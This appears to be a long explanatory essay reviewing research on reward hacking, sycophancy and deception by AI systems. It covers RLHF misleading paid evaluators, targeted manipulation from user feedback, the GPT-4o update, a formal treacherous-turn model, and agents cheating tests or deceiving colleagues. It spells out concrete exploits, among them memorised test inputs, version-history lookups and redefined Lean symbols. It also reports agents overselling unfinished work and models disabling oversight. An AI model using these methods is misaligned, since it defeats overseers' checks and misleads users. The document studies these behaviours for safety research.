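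Training can also produce something that looks like concealment. In another case from the collection, researchers trained a neural network to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A map shows far less detail than a photograph, so a perfect reconstruction should have been impossible. But the network learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, because doing so raised its score. For example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although the map showed only plain grey there.

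A slight bias in the raters is enough to start this process. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it, and measures it as the average share of an AI's answers that agree with the user across such prompts. Suppose a model agrees 10% of the time before RLHF, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The usual reward model then scores agreeing answers about 0.41 points higher. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales. If the answers differ in no other way that affects the reward, the same 60% preference raises agreement to 14% when τ is 1, to 46% when τ is 0.2, and to 86% when τ is 0.1. The AI does not need to be aware of the raters' bias for this to happen.

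In an online discussion of Christiano's ideas about designing rewards, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that training may produce behaviour that exploits a flaw in the overseer's evaluation without the AI planning it. Because training favours whatever gets a high reward, the AI might come to think about something unrelated to its overseer in a way that happens to trigger the flaw. An overseer who read its thoughts would find nothing hostile in them. This weakens the hope that an overseer who is smarter than the AI, and can see part of its thinking, will notice an attack while the AI is still planning it.

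Another researcher replied that training changes an AI gradually, so an overseer could compare successive versions and retrain from a point before the trouble began. He also expected the worst attacks to come from the AI itself rather than from the training process, which is much less intelligent. Dai answered that even an unintelligent process could find every flaw with enough computing power, and that future training methods might make sudden jumps. The other researcher admitted that it was still unclear what the overseer should look for. The claw illustrates the difficulty, since early versions that drifted towards the camera's line of sight would have looked like progress.

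### An experiment with paid evaluators

The claw's raters saw two short clips from one camera angle. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also teaches language models to mislead people hired to look for mistakes. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could measure the score and the true value separately.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average. Both models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

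The researchers trained the models on three rewards. Two were reward models for question answering, one trained to imitate people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked a program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63) and higher than that between actual correctness and human judgements (0.49).

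The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group saw outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions, without knowing which was which, and earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval of wrong answers |
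|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the two rates are comparable. On the questions, evaluators chose between two answers, so guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. RLHF with the first reward took evaluators from slightly better than guessing to worse than guessing.

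Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators could not account for it. Evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, its answers were correct more often and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

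Reading the outputs suggested that the model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent after RLHF, and its invented evidence more convincing. Before RLHF, the arguments were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. After it, the model's wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

The researchers also tried a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, on a scale where chance is 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model it did little better than chance. We would expect this if Dai is right and the model did not intend to mislead anyone, but the detector might have failed for other reasons.

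### A fault in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut the passages to less than a tenth of their usual length. The critics estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward models did not see the passages. When the critics repeated the training, the AI gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

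The critics then reran one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model, and gave both the AI and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer AI and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues had found almost no change. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations.

The original researchers defended the set-up as realistic in a reply that appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that common training software shortens texts, that smaller companies may not be able to afford long ones, and that real raters have no time to check an answer against a long document. These points are reasonable for some real training, but their original paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and had not mentioned either restriction.

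The critics also go too far in concluding that the faults explain the whole effect. When they put the faults back but kept the newer AI, correctness stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so something else about the original set-up must have contributed. They also counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and correctness fell. That definition would exclude Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same.

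The experiment still supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. With the passage cut short, the AI usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Arguing more persuasively was almost the only way left to raise the score, and the AI learned to do it. Once the AI could read the full passage, it could score well by doing the task properly. Manipulation is dangerous when it outscores the best honest work, which is most likely on tasks that the AI cannot do and the supervisor cannot check.

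The programming result is less vulnerable to the criticism. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures when it compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the model's answers, a 48% increase. In tests about marketplace advice, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and made more statements that were true but misleading. The same training therefore led to both higher ratings and more misleading language. The results don't show how much of the rise in ratings was undeserved, because the answers may have improved in other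 ways.

### Training on users' own feedback

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, agrees that training on human approval rewards manipulation. He and his colleagues had already produced striking evidence for it, in a setting where the AI has information about the person who will rate it. The AI usually has no personal information about a paid rater, so training can favour only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation and also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so training on their ratings can favour tricks tailored to the user.

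In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on feedback from simulated users, played by other language models. The users discussed personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about doing something harmful, or raised political questions. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the ones users liked and fewer like the ones they disliked.

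The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of further training, it was encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. The training method explored only through random variation in the model's replies, but that was enough to lead the model step by step away from its earlier training.

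At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers made only some users susceptible in the conversations about personal problems. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy scored highest because most users disliked bad advice and a few rewarded it.

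Such selective harm is hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests did even worse, because their questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour. On published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the problem was getting better. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it replaced outright lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user. In some other tasks, the filter left only borderline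 conversations to learn from, and the model still went on to behave in clearly harmful ways.

These results come from simulated users, and real people might not reward the same replies. In the test with 2% susceptible users, the model's input also included a description of each user's character, although the researchers say the effect did not depend on telling the model outright that someone was gullible. They found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten steps caused little more harm than training over one or two, apparently because the longer training was unstable.

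### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of this happened in a very widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

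The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The clicks probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect, so they have not been shown to be the sole cause.

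OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The automated tests had good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to expose an error in that approval. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

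Supervision also worked in one respect. By Sunday, two days after the release, wider use had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. Flattery on that scale is easy to recognise once people look for it, and the company could undo the update. A fault that affected 2% of users and looked like good advice to everyone else would not be easy to recognise, and the company could not undo it.

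Training can also reduce sycophancy when developers reward the right behavior. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that started from the same network but were later trained differently. The newer version was sycophantic about a tenth as often. Training directly against sycophancy cut its rate from 28% to 2% in one smaller model and from 52% to 28% in another.

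The model's internal mechanisms changed much less than its behaviour. The study had identified parts of the network that are active both when a model agrees with something false and when it lies, and this overlap was almost the same afterwards. The finding does not show whether sycophancy would return if the incentives changed, but it does show that behaviour can improve greatly without removing the mechanism behind the fault.

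### From training to planning

Training and planning overlap, because training can shape how an AI reasons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, though they had not trained it on written reasoning. With susceptible users, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It also often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own supposed benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

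The researchers are cautious about reading this as evidence that the model intended to manipulate, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect the process that produces its answer. If the written reasons don't affect the answer, the search for manipulative actions still happens entirely in training. If they do, training has begun to produce a planner, although that planner might sincerely describe its conduct as kind.

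### The treacherous turn

The most complete way an AI can mislead its supervisors by planning is the treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it can pursue other goals despite their supervision.

Let π be the policy that the AI is following now. Write E_S for what its supervisors expect and E_A for what the AI expects, with V again zero if nobody ever runs the AI. A treacherous turn is in preparation when

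E_S[V | π] > 0 and E_A[V | π] < 0.

The supervisors expect the AI's present course to turn out well by human standards, and the AI expects it to turn out badly. A fuller version of the condition adds that the AI expects a good result up to some later time u:

E_A[V up to time u | π] > 0.

Suppose an AI does work worth 5 units a month. Its supervisors expect this to continue for ten years, for a total of 600 units. The AI expects to do the same work for two years, until nobody can stop it, and then to pursue a goal that does people 1,000 units of harm. It therefore expects a total of 120 − 1,000, or −880 units.

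Every approval in those two years is correct. The work is worth 5 units a month, so U equals V for each action, and a perfect judge of individual actions would approve them too. The supervisors make their mistake in the larger decision to keep running the AI and give it more freedom. Judging single actions better helps prevent false approvals of those actions, but it does much less against a treacherous turn.

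A treacherous turn requires more of an AI than ordinary score-seeking does. The AI needs a goal that extends beyond the present task. It must understand that its supervisors would change or stop it if they knew of the goal, and predict well enough what will reassure them. It must also expect a time when their objections will no longer matter. Yudkowsky's sentence machine cannot make such a turn because its only goal, by design, is a high rating for its current sentence.

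An AI may well acquire the goal before it acquires the rest of what it needs to mislead its supervisors. A badly aligned AI would then give itself away for a time, as the smile-seeking AI in the earlier fable did when it tickled people. This is the best reason to hope for a warning. But the warning helps only if people recognise it as a sign of a deeper fault. If they treat the tickling as a harmless quirk, or merely forbid it, the AI keeps its goal and learns what its supervisors react to.

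### Why good behaviour stops being evidence

Passing a test is evidence for alignment only to the extent that an aligned AI is more likely to pass it than a misaligned one. Suppose that people start out 90% confident that an AI is aligned, and give a 5% chance that it is openly misaligned and a 5% chance that it is misaligned but hides it perfectly. An aligned AI passes each test 99% of the time, an openly misaligned one passes 80% of the time, and one that hides its misalignment passes exactly as often as an aligned one. The AI then passes 20 independent tests in a row.

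| Kind of AI | Probability before the tests | Probability after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 94.7% |
| Misaligned, not hiding it | 5% | 0.1% |
| Misaligned, hiding it | 5% | 5.3% |

The tests almost rule out an openly misaligned AI, so they are well worth running. But they cannot distinguish an aligned AI from one that hides its goals, and the odds between those two remain 18 to 1 however many tests the AI passes. The probability of a hidden goal rises slightly, because the tests have nearly eliminated one of the alternatives.

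This depends on perfect concealment. If the concealer slips slightly more often and passes each test 95% of the time, 20 passes in a row reduce the odds of a hidden goal by more than half, and 200 reduce them by a factor of about 3,800. So Danaher's complaint that no observation could count against a pretence is wrong about an imperfect pretender. But an AI's skill at concealment should grow with its general ability, so evidence from behaviour would be strong for weak AIs, which do little harm anyway, and would fade as the stakes rose. Tests that the AI cannot recognise as tests would stay useful for longer, since a concealer would have no reason to behave especially well in them.

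### What agents do now

Researchers have studied deception by current AI agents in some detail, though not the full treacherous turn. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tasks in 28 professional settings, from clinical medicine to aviation safety. Each of the 1,532 tasks came in two versions with the same facts. One was neutral, and the other added pressure, a reward, a lack of checking, or a conflict between demands, any of which might tempt an agent to deceive. In a simple case, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the test is whether the agent still claims to have downloaded it. Because the agent has the true facts, a false claim is less likely to be an honest mistake.

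Averaging the nine models' published rates gives the following picture.

| Type of task | Deception, neutral version | Deception, with temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 10% | 51% |
| Programming | 10% | 37% |
| Long workflows with several stages | 31% | 87% |

Another AI judged whether each agent had been deceptive and agreed with people's combined verdicts on 97 of 100 sampled cases. When tempted, agents deceived least often in programming, perhaps because tests can expose a false claim about code.

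Good behaviour in the neutral version was a poor guide to behaviour under temptation. In the long workflows, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral cases and in more than 99% of cases with a temptation. This isn't a treacherous turn, because the agent responded immediately to the temptation in its instructions rather than waiting for a chance to deceive.

Adding more temptations sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues combined all four kinds in tasks for Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and its rate of outright refusal rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that an obvious temptation triggers the model's safety training, while a subtle one looks like part of the task. They tested this on only one model and always added the temptations in the same order.

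In those tasks, the researchers supplied the temptation deliberately. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), it arose from an ordinary conflict between demands. Each agent represented one employee of a simulated company and helped assign a team's tasks. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employees refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. These agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but other agents kept asking them for reasons. An agent could not give an honest reason, keep the secret and get its employee the preferred task all at once.

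Of 140 agents built on openly available models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those misled the others, though nobody had told them to deceive. Forty-one made false claims, and 66 presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither, mostly by declining to explain. The agents could therefore have been honest, or they could have given way and accepted the other task.

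In their written reasoning, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims first acknowledged that the claim was false. Eighteen of those then argued themselves out of the doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. This resembles the motivated reasoning in the models trained on users' feedback. Adding an instruction never to lie for the employee did not reduce the rate of false claims.

These agents planned what to tell other people, and some knew at first that it was untrue, which is closer to planned deception than anything the claw did. But they misled colleagues to protect the person they worked for, in a dispute that lasted half an hour. They were also more likely to mislead when instructed to keep information confidential than when given no instructions about confidentiality. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and do not claim that their rates would hold elsewhere. They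 also cite other 2026 work that found models rarely scheme unprompted.

Some earlier experiments came closer to the treacherous turn. Xu and colleagues describe controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable oversight and then concealed this when developers questioned them. But Taraz and colleagues note that models in such tests schemed when the researchers had put a goal in their instructions. The tests show that a model can deceive people to pursue a goal, but not that ordinary training gives it a lasting goal of its own or that it would wait through months of supervision to pursue one.

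*Trilemma* also offers some evidence about whether its agents were hiding anything from the researchers. An AI preparing a treacherous turn should behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Some of the models wrote that they might be in a test but still misled their colleagues.

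## Whether more capable models exploit their evaluators more

If the argument against relying on supervision is right, AI systems will exploit their evaluators more as they grow more capable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect the same in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They reason that any score compresses many human aims into one number, so some bad work gets the same mark as good work, and a more capable model that searches harder will find more of it. They also expect the exploits to escalate with capability, from padding and flattery to manipulating the judge and finally to tampering with tests or sensors. That order is doubtful, because the simulated claw, a very simple system, exploited its camera's position.

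The main prediction is easier to test, but the results seem to conflict. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the larger of two AIs did not overoptimise more than the smaller one. The results conflict partly because studies often report a single rate that mixes three quantities.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A model exploits its evaluator only if an exploit is available (opportunity), the model can find it and carry it out (ability), and the model chooses to use it (tendency). In the simplest case, the rate of exploitation is the product of the three. Suppose half of all tasks contain an exploit. A weak model that finds 20% of these exploits and uses all the ones it finds cheats on 10% of tasks. A stronger model that finds 80% but uses only a tenth of those cheats on 4%. The stronger model cheats less often because it uses a smaller share of the exploits it finds, and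 if it used them all, it would cheat on 40% of tasks.

Opportunity alone can greatly change how often a model exploits its evaluator. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set.

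Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured the ability to exploit an evaluator separately from the tendency to do so. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing flawed tests. A program could pass the tests without solving the task in three ways, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. During training, they also showed the models a fixed set of fake solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether weak tests would accept it, and how it could get past them. A model's ability score was the share of fake solutions for which it answered all three questions well.

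After about 180 training steps, the main model had an ability score of 0.74 and cheated about 40% of the time. The researchers then switched to rewarding genuinely correct programs. Cheating fell to 3%, but the ability score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better reward had reduced cheating without removing what the model had learned about fooling the tests.

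An essay by Redwood Research on why misalignment risks rise with capability gives a reason that fits each of the three quantities. More capable AIs will probably do more reasoning that people cannot read, which makes them more likely to secretly work against their developers. People will also use them more and give them more freedom to act, and the AIs will be better at causing harm, for example by sabotaging safety research. The writer guesses that, without special countermeasures, AIs able to triple the pace of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, rising to 5% for AIs that speed up research tenfold and 25% for AIs that fully automate it. The writer calls these figures very uncertain, and they concern deliberate harm, which is much more serious than cheating on a test.

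### Model strength and training

Three other studies from 2026 compare models on tasks where cheating is possible. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, the biggest of which was to build the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the score on the visible tests exceeds the true value.

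In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the answer, in text games and had software record whether agents used them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on data and programming tasks that could be done honestly but also allowed shortcuts.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Stronger models, same tasks | Smaller gap, but never zero |
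| Zhao and colleagues | Ten times as much code to write | Gap 27 points larger among the worst cases |
| Beigi and colleagues | Models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters | Cheating rate of 8%, 48% and 65% |
| Thaman | Two DeepSeek models with different later training | Cheating rate of 0.6% and 13.9% |
| Thaman | Harder versions of the same tasks | More cheating in all 13 models |
| Roth and colleagues | Harder versions of the same games | More cheating in most models |

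Cheating and poor engineering can both produce a gap, so the smaller gaps in Zhao and colleagues' stronger models do not necessarily mean that these models cheated less. Some agents clearly did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an honest, mediocre programmer may also write features that work separately and fail together. In either case, a supervisor who looked only at the visible tests would approve faulty work, and could not tell the strong models from the weak ones, because nearly all the agents passed almost all of those tests.

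When agents kept revising their programs, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often grew.

Model size had opposite effects in two experiments that trained models on imperfect rewards. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about images, larger models hacked the reward less, although the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the better of two rewards. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, larger models cheated more. Their smallest model had an ability score of only 0.10, so it probably understood the tests too poorly to exploit them. The flawed tests rewarded cheating, so training encouraged it in any model that could cheat. Beigi and colleagues describe a threshold-like pattern, but they report only three sizes, so the rise between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters could equally be gradual.

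Size can also change how a model responds to further training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model on labels it helps to generate. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in none of the runs, and reward hacking increased on average. There were few runs at the larger size, but the result suggests that a fix tested on a small model may not work on a large one.

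Training can greatly affect how often a model cheats, even when size stays the same. The two DeepSeek models that Thaman compared, V3 and R1-Zero, have the same 671-billion-parameter design and the same initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often, although it succeeded on only slightly more tasks (81% against 78%). The comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because all of the later training differed.

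A model's success rate is also a weak predictor of how often it cheats. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded on about 88% of tasks, but Claude never cheated in the standard versions and o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating was only about 0.26. In Roth and colleagues' results for 12 models, the correlation between cheating and winning honestly was about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the weakest model.

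Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), reviewing METR's reports in *EvalSafetyGap*, decline to infer any general effect of scale from reward hacking rates in different models, because those rates do not separate the effect of scale from the effects of training, prompting, architecture and the mix of tasks. They want researchers to report whether a model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs it had, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed. Beigi and colleagues come closest to isolating size, since they gave models from one family the same reward and training budget, but their result may not hold for a reward with different flaws.

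### Why harder tasks lead to more cheating

Thaman's harder tasks had the same shortcuts as the standard ones, but successful honest attempts took a median of 23 actions, up from 12. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder tasks, which chance is unlikely to explain. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated at all on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, though these two increases are too small to be significant on their own.

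Cheating also rose sharply when Thaman chained five or more tasks together. The fifth step was the first that agents could not check themselves, so they had to submit work without knowing whether it would pass.

Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Most models then cheated more, although each combination of model, game and difficulty was run only ten times. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating, but never to zero. In longer sessions, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again in later games.

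These results and Zhao and colleagues' finding can both be true if models turn to exploits mainly when honest work fails. On a fixed task, a stronger model fails less often, so it would cheat less often. But people give stronger models harder work. The made-up figures below assume that a model always tries an honest solution first.

| Model and tasks | Solves honestly | Cheats successfully when stuck | Share of passes that are false |
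|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary tasks | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| Strong model, same tasks | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong model, harder tasks | 40% | 50% | 43% |

The strong model is much better at cheating, but it would look more trustworthy than the weak model in a test that gave both the same tasks. Users would find it less trustworthy if they gave it tasks as hard for it as the ordinary tasks were for the weak model.

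### Successive generations on the same tasks

Some newer models cheated more than older ones on tasks that both had passed, so the need to cheat cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing attempts on five sets of tasks, using AI judges to look for evidence that an agent had knowingly exploited the test. The biggest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software. On 49 tasks that both Claude models passed, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%. On 104 tasks that both GPT models passed, GPT-5.1 cheated on 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 68%.

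The agents often cheated by looking up the real fix in the project's version history. This is usually quicker than working out the fix, so a model may do it even when it could solve the task honestly. Making models stronger doesn't remove this incentive, because looking up the fix can still be quicker.

Cheating rates then fell steeply. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks and cheated on 4 of them. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of those 36, and on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 did not pass. GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of the 104 tasks and cheated on none. The newest models were more capable in general but cheated far less, so exploitation does not always rise with capability.

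It isn't clear why the rates fell, and Luo and colleagues do not credit the fall to better alignment. They did not give every model the same access to version histories and the internet, so both the rise and the fall may partly reflect changes in the opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Beigi and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because their model could still cheat during the period when it almost never did.

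Impossible tasks are a harsher test, because the only way to pass them is to cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when told not to. Both rates were high, though lower than those of earlier models.

Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in the time they would take a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts left too little data for a useful estimate. METR considered none of its figures robust, so nobody could confidently say how capable the model was or how its cheating compared with its capability.

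### Search by many agents

Developers increasingly have many agents work together, which makes finding an exploit more likely even if no single agent improves. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one in a team of 16 cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. Once one agent finds an exploit, the others may only need to copy it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of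 their teammates' programs. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 94% figure is for that one model, and others varied widely. When the record contained a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown accepted cheats in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these comparisons may not hold in other settings.

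Vaid considers two reasons for the copying. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, and it also shows the agent how to cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the apparent permission mattered. But most agents still copied, and every correct program had failed, so seeing the method probably mattered too.

A supervisor can reject almost every cheat and still fail to stop an exploit from spreading if other agents can read what it rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway.

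The spread had limits. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A warning from an honest agent also reduced copying, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat. Of the warned agents, 82% copied a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

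Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but in a Google DeepMind experiment an agent found one without such help. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that 100 agents working together correctly solved 37 of 71 open mathematics problems in about an hour. One agent then discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the other 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the grader used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, but let agents redefine the symbols in a theorem. An agent could therefore turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement without changing its wording, and the grader could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

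### When the evaluator is a person

Most of the evaluators in these studies are tests and programs, which an AI system cannot flatter, persuade or wear out, and copying a stored answer does not change anyone's beliefs. The studies are therefore good evidence that AI systems can find and use flaws in whatever scores them, but weak evidence about manipulative actions. They may also exaggerate the danger in one respect, because a test repeats the same mistake until someone fixes it, while a person may notice that something looks odd.

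Few experiments compare weaker and stronger models with people as the judges. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but they compared models before and after training. In the persuasion experiments, larger models changed people's minds somewhat more than smaller ones did, but the participants were not supervising any work.

A second essay by Redwood Research, based mainly on one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes AIs that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large tasks that were hard to check. The writer's impression is that AIs are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, which in the terms used here means that U is rising faster than V.

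AI reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. Some write-ups convinced a reviewer that the AI had achieved something when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because attempts that cheated looked better but achieved less. A larger reviewer is not necessarily harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the scoring. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than some models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

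These observations come from unusually difficult work, and the writer thinks ordinary programming under close supervision would show far fewer problems. The newer of the two models was also better at finishing tasks it had started. The writer doubts that the AIs were sabotaging the work on purpose, and suspects that habits learned in training, together with motivated reasoning, explain most of the problems. But the AIs usually admitted that a task was incomplete when asked directly, so the writer thinks they may have known this at some level.

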